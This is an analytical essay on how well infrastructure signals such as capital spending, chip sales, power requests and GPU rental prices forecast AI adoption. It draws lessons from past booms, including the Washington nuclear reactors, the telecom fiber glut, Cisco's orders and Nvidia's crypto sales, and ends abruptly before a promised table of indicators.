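The AI boom has not yet been through a downturn, so its record can't show how chip sales or power requests behave when demand weakens. Earlier booms in electricity, telecommunications and computer hardware did end, and researchers have since worked out how much people used each technology. Investment grew much faster than use in some cases, while in others use kept growing even though the usual signals were flat or falling.

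### Nuclear reactors for a shortage that never came

By the early 1970s, electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest had grown about 7% a year for two decades, enough to double every ten years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*. Planners extended the trend, concluded that the region would run short of power by the 1980s, and backed a plan by the Washington Public Power Supply System, an agency of local utilities, to build five nuclear reactors.

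Demand grew far more slowly than the utilities had forecast. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, which plans the region's power supply, reports that their forecasts were too high by as much as 600 to 1,600 megawatts a year, or the output of half to one and a half reactors. The agency building the five reactors finished only one. Its cost estimate for all five rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981, and in August 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history.

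The forecasters had ignored price. Electricity in the region was so cheap that utilities expected customers to accept increases without using less. But the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that had guaranteed three of the reactors, had to pay for them by raising its rates by 107%, 61%, 54% and 22% between December 1979 and November 1983:

2.07 × 1.61 × 1.54 × 1.22 ≈ 6.3

The price of power rose more than sixfold in four years, and the region's electricity use was already falling in 1981. A weak economy probably contributed to the decline, but building for the forecast demand also helped prevent that demand from appearing.

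The forecasts seemed to confirm one another because Bonneville had prepared many of them. It made forecasts for small utilities that had no forecasters of their own. The utilities passed these to an industry committee, which added them up and reported the total back to Bonneville.

A better forecast was available before the utilities committed to the last two reactors. In January 1976 Seattle published a study that allowed for energy conservation and for customers using less as prices rose. That July the city declined to join the project, while 88 other utilities signed contracts to pay for the reactors even if they never produced power. CoreWeave's customers sign similar take-or-pay contracts for computing today. In 1983 Washington's supreme court ruled that the state's utilities had lacked the authority to sign the reactor contracts, and the default followed within two months.

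Forecasters made the same mistake nationally. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, found that the industry's yearly projections since 1974 had all been too high. A chart from NREL, a US government energy laboratory, shows that in 1977 utilities expected electricity demand to grow 5.7% a year, or 74% over ten years. In 1992 they expected 2.0% a year, or 22% over ten years. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* attributes the errors up to 1983 to an unexpectedly slow economy and to high prices that either lasted longer or affected demand more than forecasters expected.

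### Half of America's electricity for computers

In May 1999 *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. They predicted from the rapid growth in computers and internet equipment that computing would soon need half of US electricity. According to *AI won't use as much electricity as we are told*, they expected this within a decade. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, gives 2020 as the deadline in the coal industry's version of the claim.

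The claim was wrong by either date. Koomey's *My new study of data center electricity use in 2010* estimates that datacenters used between 1.7% and 2.2% of US electricity that year. Their share was still only about 4.4% in 2023. These figures leave out computers in homes and offices, but those never used nearly enough electricity to make up the difference. A 2002 study by Kawamoto, Koomey and colleagues at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted office and network equipment, multiplied the count of each type by the power it used, and estimated the total at about 2% of national electricity use.

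Huber and Mills correctly saw that computers were spreading, but they overestimated how much electricity each one used. In 2000 they wrote that the network behind one handheld organizer used as much electricity as a refrigerator, a figure that Koomey and others later refuted. Koomey's *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die* lists a separate study by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little that confirmed the laboratory's lower estimates. It also describes a check by the energy analyst Joe Romm. If the internet had needed so much power, the American economy should have begun to use more electricity per dollar of output, but it used less.

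Lovins argues that belief in the claim led companies to build hundreds of unneeded power plants. That probably overstates the influence of one article and its supporters, since newly deregulated electricity markets also encouraged construction.

### Internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

In April 1998 the US Commerce Department published an estimate from UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. Telecom companies and their investors concluded that existing networks would soon be full, and the companies laid fiber-optic cable across the country.

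Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, estimated the traffic on backbones, the main long-distance links. The table shows his figures for each December, from *Traffic Growth and Network Spending*.

| Year | Terabytes a month on US backbones |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 16.3 |
| 1996 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 |

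UUNET's claim that traffic doubled every 100 days had once been nearly true. Traffic grew 92-fold between 1994 and 1996, or doubled about every 112 days. From 1997 it doubled about once a year. It therefore grew about 16-fold in the four years to the end of 2001, whereas UUNET's rate would have multiplied it by 25,000.

The faster rate, a doubling every three months, was obviously impossible. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had grown that fast from 1994 to 2000, each of 500 million users would have been receiving 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most of them had modems that could handle at most 28,000 bits per second, and they were typically online for less than an hour a day.

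Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* compares growth in capacity and demand from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001. The length of long-distance fiber grew fivefold, and better equipment let each fiber carry 100 times as much. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

Demand grew so much less than internet traffic because the internet was a small part of the network. In 1997 it used about 10% of long-distance bandwidth. Companies' private data lines used 45% and were growing 40% a year, and telephone calls used the other 45% and were growing 10% a year. If total demand in 1997 was 100, then four years later it was:

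10 × 2⁴ + 45 × 1.4⁴ + 45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 399

Investors had therefore made two errors. They relied on a growth rate from a brief spurt, and they applied it to the whole network even though it covered only a tenth of the network.

The price of a fast link between Los Angeles and New York fell from $1.8 million a year in 2000 to $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002, according to the Richmond Fed. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports more than 60 telecom bankruptcies by 2002.

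Even then, people disagreed about how much fiber was idle. The bank Merrill Lynch calculated that carriers were using less than 3% of US fiber capacity. Compound Semiconductor's *Debate rages over fiber glut* reports both this figure and a study that found demand had reached at least 70% of supply, the level at which carriers usually expand, on 14 of 22 routes. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* attributes some of the confusion to analysts comparing different things. Much of the fiber was "dark", meaning that no carrier had attached equipment to it. If carriers had equipped 4% of the fiber and were using 70% of that, they were using 2.8% of the total, so both figures could be right. Estimates of idle AI chips also depend on what the total includes, since some chips are still waiting for a building or for power.

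### Why engineers didn't correct the claim

Many engineers knew the traffic claim was false. Odlyzko's *off-topic*, a summary of what network engineers told him in 2010, reports that veterans at large carriers had stopped believing it by the late 1990s but rarely said so in public. Some didn't want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. Others found the claim useful, because managers approved expansion plans more easily if the internet seemed to be growing extremely fast.

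AT&T's internet unit was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year, while the company's researchers had measured a doubling. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold a year, so its market share was rising. Odlyzko recalls that when he explained this to the unit's staff in late 2000, many seemed disappointed. The belief that AT&T was losing ground had helped them get money from the rest of the company.

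The capacity figures also seemed to support the claim. Carriers had run short of equipment in 1997, and when suppliers caught up, capacity grew very quickly for a while. Most of UUNET's statements between 1998 and 2000 appear to have been about its network's capacity, but listeners thought they were about traffic.

SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, published statistics on its link to the United States that provide a small test of whether new capacity creates its own demand. In December 1998 SWITCH tripled the capacity of the badly congested link. Traffic rose briefly and then returned to its usual rate. Between May 1996 and February 2001, traffic grew 88% a year and capacity 165%, or roughly 20-fold and 100-fold over the period. Users valued the faster connection, but the share of the link in use fell by about four-fifths.

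### Internet use grew through the crash

Telecom investment fell in 2002, wrongly suggesting that the internet was shrinking. Traffic had roughly doubled in 2001, and in 2003 *Internet Traffic Growth* still put growth at close to a doubling each year. Wired (2004) reported that worldwide traffic had more than doubled in the year to mid-2004, while the price of long-distance capacity fell 55% in the United States and 49% in Europe.

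Companies cut spending because they had far more fiber than they needed and could serve several years of new traffic by attaching equipment to cables already in the ground. Odlyzko notes that telecom companies' total revenue kept rising through the crash, with wireless services booming. The collapse was among suppliers of equipment and long-distance capacity, so investment was a misleading measure of both the direction and the size of the change in telecom use.

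### Cisco's orders

Cisco sold much of the equipment that directs internet traffic. Its sales rose 55% in the year to July 2000, and its finance chief later said that demand had exceeded the company's expectations for most of 2000. Parts were scarce, so Cisco stocked up on those that took longest to arrive and promised to buy more. In April 2001, it announced that it expected quarterly revenue to fall about 30%, from $6.7 billion to roughly $4.7 billion (Cisco, 2001). Its annual report for that year records a $2.25 billion charge for inventory it no longer expected to use.

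Some of the orders were probably duplicates. When a product is out of stock, a buyer can order it from two distributors and cancel whichever order is slower. If 60 buyers each want one router but place two orders, the manufacturer sees a backlog of 120. Once it ships 60 routers, the buyers cancel the other 60 orders. If the manufacturer has already bought parts for 120 routers, half the parts are surplus.

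In a mathematical model by the business researchers Mor Armony and Erica Plambeck, a manufacturer that doesn't know about duplicate orders overestimates demand and eventually builds too much capacity. Plambeck says in MHL News that Cisco failed to allow for duplicates in its backlog and so expected strong demand after the technology economy had begun to slow. The model shows that duplicates could have caused the write-down, but nobody has published a count of them. Cisco blamed a sudden fall in demand, which was clearly part of the cause, since telecom companies were failing.

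Power companies have had a similar experience with datacenters. According to the Bulletin, datacenter requests to the utility AEP Ohio fell from 30 to 13 gigawatts after it imposed stricter requirements in 2025, and requests in Texas may also shrink once the state finishes its audit.

### Nvidia's other customers

Nvidia's sales of graphics chips for video games grew quickly in 2017. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) later found that Nvidia had failed to disclose that cryptocurrency mining was a significant part of this growth. Miners used the same chips to earn digital coins by performing the calculations that verify transactions. Without that disclosure, an outsider would naturally have concluded that more people were buying gaming computers. In a settlement announced in May 2022, Nvidia paid $5.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

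The chip sales were real, but people misjudged what buyers were using the chips for. When cryptocurrency prices fell in 2018, miners stopped buying, and stores were left with unsold stock. Nvidia reported that its gaming revenue in the quarter to January 2019 fell 45% from a year earlier. Weak demand in China also contributed to the drop, but gamers had not suddenly lost interest.

Investors could hardly have separated miners from gamers using Nvidia's published figures. But Nvidia itself "had information indicating that cryptomining was a significant factor" in the growth, according to the SEC's order, which NYU Law quotes in its database of such cases.

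### Eight years of computing growth that barely used more power

Between 2010 and 2018, electricity use by the world's datacenters rose 6%, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours, while the number of "compute instances" (virtual machines that run on physical servers) rose 550%. Both figures come from research by Eric Masanet, Koomey and other colleagues. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) summarizes the research, and Axios' *Study* (2020) called it the first major attempt in a decade at a global estimate.

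A forecaster who relied on electricity data would have concluded that computing grew less than 1% a year. It actually grew about 26% a year. The opposite method would have failed as badly, because multiplying the electricity use of 2010 by 6.5 gives 1,261 terawatt-hours, six times the true figure. Electricity use per instance fell about 20% a year and almost canceled the growth in computing:

6.5 × 0.80⁸ ≈ 1.1

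Servers became more efficient, and software let one machine do work that had needed several. Companies also moved their computing from small server rooms to large cloud datacenters, which used less electricity for cooling. An instance is a rough unit because virtual machines vary in size, but no plausible correction would bring 550% down to 6%.

In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency sent Congress a forecast that datacenter electricity use would rise rapidly, but actual use in 2010 was well below the forecast. Koomey attributes most of the gap to companies installing fewer servers than expected, and a smaller part to efficiency.

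Efficiency doesn't always keep up with demand. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025) notes that datacenter electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, before the industry made efficiency a priority. It began to rise quickly again in the United States after 2020. The relationship between power and computing was therefore stable for years at a time and then changed, which is worse for a forecaster than a relationship that is always weak.

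### Factories took forty years to benefit from electricity

The first central power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, described this delay at a time when economists were puzzled that computers had not raised productivity.

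Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s. Total factor productivity, or output relative to the labor and capital used, grew about five percentage points a year faster in that decade than in the previous one. David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration.

Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. It turned the same long shafts, which drove every machine in the building through belts. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-story factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But most owners already had a working factory and no reason to replace it early.

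Power stations correctly signaled an economic change, but it took about 40 years to arrive. A forecaster in 1890 who expected a quick effect would have been wrong, and so would one in 1910 who concluded that electricity had little effect on productivity. AI users don't have to wait for new buildings, and new technologies now reach countries much faster than they did in 1900. But companies still have to reorganize work around AI, and datacenter construction doesn't measure their progress.

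### Two false alarms in early 2025

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing almost $600 billion in market value. A week earlier, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released a model that was nearly as good as the best American ones and reportedly much cheaper to build. Investors reasoned that if good models needed fewer chips, developers would buy fewer. Part of the shock came from a training cost of about $5.6 million, which covered only the final training run, not the research before it.

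Developers and cloud companies bought more chips instead. The world's stock of AI computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025, and the largest hyperscalers' capital spending was still growing by more than 80% a year in late 2026. AI use also rose, most clearly in China. The share of people using AI there more than doubled after DeepSeek released its free chatbot, so the release that made chip stocks fall also spread AI to more people.

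This doesn't prove that cheaper models raised demand for chips, because spending might have risen even faster without the efficiency gain. Koomey, Schmidt and Das added a note to their guide that innovations like DeepSeek's could reduce future electricity demand compared with earlier expectations. That may still be true of the electricity needed for each task, even though total demand has grown.

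In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had canceled datacenter leases for a couple of hundred megawatts. In March they reported that it had also abandoned projects totaling about 2 gigawatts in the United States and Europe. Many investors took this as evidence that Microsoft had ordered more capacity than it needed.

Microsoft later spent about $88 billion in the fiscal year to June 2025, more than the $80 billion it had planned, and a year later it could not meet demand for its cloud services. The analysts' reports may well have been accurate, but a count of canceled leases leaves out new ones, and a company can give up one site because it prefers another. TD Cowen also reported that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity. If so, the cancellations changed who would use the datacenters but not how many there would be.

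Higher spending after an alarm is weak evidence that the alarm was false. Telecom companies kept building for more than two years after Odlyzko and a colleague first published their traffic measurements in October 1998. Growth in the use of AI, including the number of tokens that Google's business customers use, is better evidence that an alarm about AI was false.

### Recurring causes, and where AI differs

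Most of the failures have one of six causes, and each has a counterpart in AI.

| Cause | Earlier case | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters extend a short burst of growth | Internet traffic in 1995 and 1996 | Coding-agent use that doubles every month |
| Customers order more than they need | Cisco's backlog | Duplicate requests for grid connections |
| Several figures depend on one source | Power forecasts in the Northwest | Circular financing |
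| Buyers use the hardware for something else | Nvidia's gaming chips | Research, advertising and internal agents |
| Each unit of hardware starts to do more | Datacenters from 2010 to 2018 | Better chips and algorithms |
| Users have to reorganize before they benefit | Factory electrification | Firms redesigning work around AI |

AI resembles the fiber boom most closely in its efficiency gains. Fiber capacity grew 500-fold, with new cable contributing a factor of 5 and better equipment a factor of 100. Even without new cable, companies would have had far more capacity than they needed. A surplus of AI capacity could likewise appear without excess datacenter construction if output per unit of AI compute keeps rising as fast as Korinek and McKelvey estimate.

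So far, AI users have used up the gains by choosing better models, letting them reason for longer and running agents. Internet users in the 1990s had less opportunity to do this because slow modems limited what they could receive. AI users face looser limits, but companies still have to find work for their agents and check the results.

Prices are the clearest difference between the telecom and AI buildouts. The price of long-distance capacity fell by two-thirds in 2001, whereas a shortage of AI chips raised their rental prices in early 2026. But a current shortage doesn't show that demand will last. Cisco was short of parts for much of 2000, and its revenue collapsed within months.

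AI chips also age much faster than fiber. If fiber supply and demand were in balance in 1997, capacity was 125 times demand by 2001, and demand would have had to double every year for seven years to catch up. Cables could last that long, but AI chips last only three to six years, so owners of surplus chips would probably lose more of their investment. The surplus would shrink sooner, though, because owners could stop replacing old chips.

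The hyperscalers, the largest buyers, are richer than the telecom startups were and have other businesses to support them. A wave of bankruptcies among them is therefore unlikely, though AI developers and smaller cloud companies that depend on investors and lenders are more exposed. The hyperscalers can also afford to keep building for longer after demand weakens, so a drop in their spending might come later as a warning than it did with the telecom companies.

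Forecasters now have more direct evidence of AI use than they had of internet use in the 1990s. The US government stopped funding the internet backbone after 1994, and most private carriers then kept their traffic figures to themselves. For AI, forecasters have regular adoption surveys, payment data and some token counts. But companies still don't disclose how much of their computing serves outside customers, and that kind of information would have exposed the traffic claim and the sales to miners.

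### Are the remembered cases a biased sample?

The cases above can show how infrastructure signals fail but not how often, because historians are more likely to write about failures. People write histories of the Washington reactors, for example, because the plan failed. Suppose 90 of 100 signals proved right and 10 misled, and historians wrote about two of the successes and eight of the failures. A reader of those histories would conclude that such signals mislead 80% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

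Several signals were right. In the 1950s the United Nations projected world electricity demand from the rapid growth of the time, and BNN Bloomberg (2021) reports that the projection for 1975 was only 7% too low. The projection for 2000 was almost 49% too high because growth had slowed by then. Housing permits have been a useful guide to construction for decades. The jump in AI chip sales in 2023 was also a correct sign that AI use would keep growing.

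Even in the fiber boom, builders were right that internet use would grow. It grew enormously, and people eventually used much of the capacity. But the builders misjudged how much they needed and when, and that mistake bankrupted many of them.

Complete series of forecasts avoid the selection problem, and they suggest that forecasters really do tend to overestimate electricity demand. Nelson and colleagues examined every annual projection since 1974 and found that all had been too high. Koomey and colleagues compiled forecasts from 14 utilities and grid operators that produce about three-quarters of US electricity, and found that projections typically exceeded actual generation between 2009 and 2023. However, both series cover periods when growth was slowing or already slow. According to NREL, demand was exceeding forecasts by the early 1990s, and utilities had begun to raise them. A later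 article argued that the industry consistently forecast too little growth. A reply in *Letters to the Editor* in Public Utilities Fortnightly objected that forecasters assume average weather, so a hot summer can make a sound forecast look too low.

Underestimating demand can also cause harm. In August 2020 a heat wave pushed California's electricity demand above what planners had prepared for, and nearly half a million people lost power.

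Past failures can also make people too skeptical. *AI won't use as much electricity as we are told* used the 1999 claim to argue against forecasts of rising demand, and in late 2024 it said the AI boom was probably already reaching a plateau. The world's AI computing capacity then tripled in a year. The Bulletin reports that by mid-2026 US electricity use had risen more than 4% since the release of ChatGPT, more than in the previous 15 years combined, though datacenters were only one of the reasons.

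## How can forecasters use infrastructure measures?

The most defensible use of infrastructure data is to set an upper limit on forecasts of AI use. AI models can't do more work than their chips allow, so a forecast that exceeds the available capacity must be wrong unless each chip starts to do more.

### How many agents could run at once?

Epoch AI defines one H100e as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token and performs two operations with each. At full speed, one H100e could process about 31,000 tokens a second. A coding agent typically reads about 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, so about 1,200 of the tokens processed each second would be output. In practice, chips reach about 65% of their peak speed, which reduces the output to about 770 tokens a second.

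Sevilla fitted a more detailed model, which also covers the time chips spend moving data, to 111 real experiments and got almost the same result. The 65% comes from that fit, so the two results are not fully independent. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold Blackwell chips equivalent to about 8 million H100e. Sevilla estimated that they could generate 6 billion tokens a second, or 750 per H100e. The rate per H100e rises to 2,500 when each request has only 8,000 input tokens and falls to about 63 when it has 128,000. Long inputs slow generation because the chip has to fetch stored data about the whole text for each new token.

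The number of agents that could run at once is then:

agents = H100e serving users × output tokens per second per H100e ÷ output tokens per second per agent

| Assumption | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| H100e serving outside users, end of 2025 | 3 million | 3–13 million |
| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | 25,000 | 128,000–8,000 |
| Output tokens per second per H100e | 750 | 63–2,500 |
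| Output tokens per second per agent | 35 | Held fixed |
| **Agents running at once** | **64 million** | **5–930 million** |

The calculation also assumes that every chip is busy all day, that older chips perform as well per H100e as Blackwells, and that all agents use a model like Kimi K2.6, though the best closed models are probably larger. Correcting any of these assumptions would lower the total, which is acceptable for an upper limit. However, agents often pause while a program runs, so more of them could share a chip.

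Even this rough limit can rule out some forecasts. Sevilla estimates that capacity for a fixed model grows 3.4-fold a year, which would take the central figure to about 220 million agents by the end of 2026. Someone who predicts a billion such agents by then has to explain where the rest of the capacity will come from. They might expect developers to move chips from research to serving customers, or customers to choose smaller models.

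The number of AI agents that a given supply of chips can run depends heavily on the model. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. Those chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro.

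Li and Bye also calculated that if a fifth of the capacity served paying customers at current prices, it would earn $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will grow fast enough to use the capacity. Lower prices could also close the gap, since a drop of three-quarters would reduce the estimate to $0.65–1.3 trillion with the same number of agents running.

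Forecasters can set a more reliable limit on the number of tokens AI generates than on the amount of work it does. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models generated about 19 trillion tokens a day and tried to convert this into "digital workers". A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in a working day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI's final estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and it covered only tasks that AI could already do.

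Actual use can also be far below the limit. Sevilla cites an estimate that all providers worldwide process 5 billion tokens a second, including both input and output. If models read 25 tokens for each one they write, about 190 million of those are output tokens, which is 3% of what the Blackwell chips alone could produce. Yet AI chips were hard to rent at the time. Research, training and recommendation systems use many of the chips, and many customers choose larger models than Kimi K2.6. Forecasters therefore need other evidence to tell whether capacity is limiting use.

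### Scarce chips and idle chips

Suppose a cloud company can serve 100 million requests a day and its customers want to make 130 million. If it adds 20% more chips, use rises by 20%. If customers want to make only 70 million, the same chips add nothing:

use = the smaller of capacity and demand

New capacity therefore predicts new use only while chips are scarce. Three signals help forecasters judge whether they are.

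| Signal | When chips are scarce | When chips are idle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental prices | Rise, even for old chips | Fall | Also rise when servers cost more |
| Waiting times | Weeks or months | Little or none | Customers may join several queues |
| Utilization | Close to the practical maximum | Low | Few owners publish it |

Rents for old chips are especially useful because they normally fall as better chips arrive. In late 2025 most of the industry expected H100 rents to fall, but the price of a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Epoch AI puts the industry-wide rise in early 2026 at about 30%.

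Waiting times also indicated a shortage. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis helps buyers find chips and sells price data, so it benefits from interest in the shortage, but its account is consistent with Sevilla's observation that Anthropic cut its customers' usage limits at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times.

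Demand caused only part of the rise in rents for computing. Memory prices rose so sharply in early 2026 that server makers raised their own prices, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new installations. These supply problems can raise rents even if customers want no more computing than before. Capacity is still scarce, so customers would use new chips, but a forecaster shouldn't treat the whole rise in rents as growth in demand.

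For chips rented by the hour, SemiAnalysis considers utilization a better signal than price, because cloud companies usually set a fixed price and change it only when nearly all the chips are taken or too many are idle. But rented chips aren't always in use. During the shortage, customers held on to hourly rentals for fear of not getting them back, although some sublet their spare capacity.

GPU rents were still high in late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October, 29% above the $2.74 customers were paying in the transactions it cites. The $2.74 is 17% above the March contract price, though the two measures cover different kinds of rental. H100 and H200 rents rose again in the last week of November. The newer B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 and the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes'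 *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), but one week of mixed changes is no evidence that rents have started to fall.

The shortage doesn't extend to every chip. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) tracks advertised hourly prices by the age of the chip. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group and from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023. For older chips, it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of listings changes from month to month, so the size of the increase for the newest chips is doubtful. The fall for the oldest chips suggests that customers want chips that run current models well, and that a forecaster shouldn't count old chips as spare capacity.

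### Why rising capital spending is weak evidence of adoption

Hyperscalers build for the demand they expect in a few years, and none wants to run short while a competitor has chips to spare. Their capital spending could therefore rise for a long time whether businesses were adopting AI quickly or slowly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little a forecaster learns from such a signal:

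new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal if adoption is fast ÷ chance of the signal if adoption is slow)

Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking that fast and slow adoption are equally likely. The percentages below are illustrative.

| Signal | Chance if fast | Chance if slow | New probability of fast adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex rises by more than 50% | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| Capex rises by less, or falls | 5% | 15% | 25% |
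| AI revenue from firms outside technology doubles | 80% | 20% | 80% |

A big rise in capex raises a forecaster's probability of fast adoption by only three percentage points, because the rise was likely whether adoption was fast or slow. A disappointing figure lowers that probability much more, because it is unlikely in either case but even less likely if adoption is fast. Revenue from inference for hospitals, banks and manufacturers is more useful because it depends on those organizations using AI.

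AI developers don't publish revenue by customers' industry. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. This is strong evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how much of the revenue came from hospitals and how much from startups that sell coding tools to other startups. Adoption surveys that list industries separately are the nearest substitute for that breakdown.

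Bayes' rule also shows how far off a forecast can be when forecasters count one decision as several pieces of evidence. Suppose capex, chip sales, order backlogs and power requests all rise, and each rise is 1.5 times as likely if adoption is fast as if it is not. Four independent rises would raise the probability of fast adoption from 50% to 84%. But if all four rose because one AI developer signed one large contract, they count as one piece of evidence, and the probability should rise only to 60%.

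### Forecasts of capital spending were too low

Infrastructure is itself hard to forecast. In April 2025, Jander's *Why Hyperscaler Capex Could Drop in 2026* reported that the research firm Futuriom expected hyperscalers' capex to fall 20–30% in 2026. Capex was on track to exceed 22% of the companies' revenue in 2025, compared with an average of 11–16% in the previous four years. Futuriom expected the share to move back toward that average once the companies had absorbed their new equipment.

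Wall Street analysts expected spending to grow in 2026, but they underestimated by how much. In December 2025, their average forecast for 2026 was $527 billion, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Fitzgerald adds up the forecasts that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft gave for their own 2026 spending. The total was more than $640 billion in January (including an estimate for Microsoft) and $720–740 billion in October.

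These forecasts cover slightly different companies, since Futuriom's five are the four American ones plus the Chinese company Alibaba. But the four American companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, over twice their total for all of 2024, so no cut at Alibaba could have produced the expected fall.

Goldman Sachs doesn't name the hyperscalers it counts. It puts their capex in the third quarter of 2025 at $106 billion, while Fitzgerald's growth rate implies about $114 billion for his four companies. Including a fifth company should have made Goldman Sachs's total higher, so the difference probably comes from definitions, such as whether finance leases count. Scaling up the $527 billion by the same ratio gives about $567 billion. The midpoint of the October guidance is still 29% above that.

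Analysts had made the same mistake at the start of both 2024 and 2025, when they expected growth of about 20% and it exceeded 50%. A forecaster who assumed that 2025's growth would continue would have done much better. The four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. Growth of 70% a year, Epoch AI's figure for hyperscalers, would have raised that to about $425 billion in 2025 and $720 billion in 2026.

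That rule has worked only because the boom has continued, and it will fail badly in the year the boom ends. Goldman Sachs calculated that hyperscalers would need to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the peak of the 1990s telecom boom, and the October guidance exceeds that. Fitzgerald still considers $1 trillion likely in 2027.

Forecasts of computing capacity have a shorter record. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicted that capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. That rate implies about 20 million at the end of 2025, the same as Epoch AI's later count of chips sold. Growth has since been faster than the forecast assumed.

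### Models that start from compute

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduced an economic model that links AI investment to economic growth. In the model, investment buys chips and research, which increase the compute available for training and inference. More compute lets AI perform more of the tasks that people do. This automation raises output, and part of the gain funds further investment in AI. Users can change the assumptions and see how they affect the results.

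The main assumptions are how much compute it takes to automate all tasks, how quickly the world can add chips, and how far the remaining human tasks hold back the rest. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes several of these as highly uncertain. With the default values, the model implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025 and that its economy will grow 23% in 2027. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho, who helped build the model, consider that growth rate extremely unlikely.

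GATE projects such large investments because full automation would be enormously valuable. People worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year from work, so even a huge investment would pay off if it brought automation forward. When Potlogea and Ho added uncertainty among investors and assumed that AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, the initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above what companies were spending.

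Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. The second explanation seems at least as likely. GATE treats a task as automated once AI can do it and doesn't model the time firms need to adopt the technology, so it can't be used to predict adoption from compute. Epoch AI describes the outputs as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions.

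GATE's treatment of uncertainty is still a useful guide for forecasters. In one optional version, the model's decision-maker starts with several possible relationships between compute and automation and gives each a probability. When a larger model appears, the decision-maker sees what share of tasks it can automate and discards every relationship that doesn't match. If three relationships had probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and the result ruled out the last, the first two would rise to 62.5% and 37.5%. The decision-maker learns from what AI can do at a given level of compute, and could not rule out any relationship from a rise in investment alone.

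Epoch AI has also used compute data to ask when the leading developers will run out of chips to take over from other users. In its illustration, the two largest developers quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, and they reach 80% of the total in five years. That result depends heavily on the growth rates. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, the two developers reach 80% in about three years. If the world's compute triples but theirs grows only 3.5-fold, they take nine years.

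After that point, the leading developers could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require capex to more than double every year. If capex doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks spending that much is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Chip sales would also predict the leading developers' growth better than they do now, because those developers could no longer expand by taking a larger share of the chips.

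### Which indicators to use, and when

No single measure works at every forecast horizon. The lead times in this table are approximate and depend on supply conditions staying roughly as they are.

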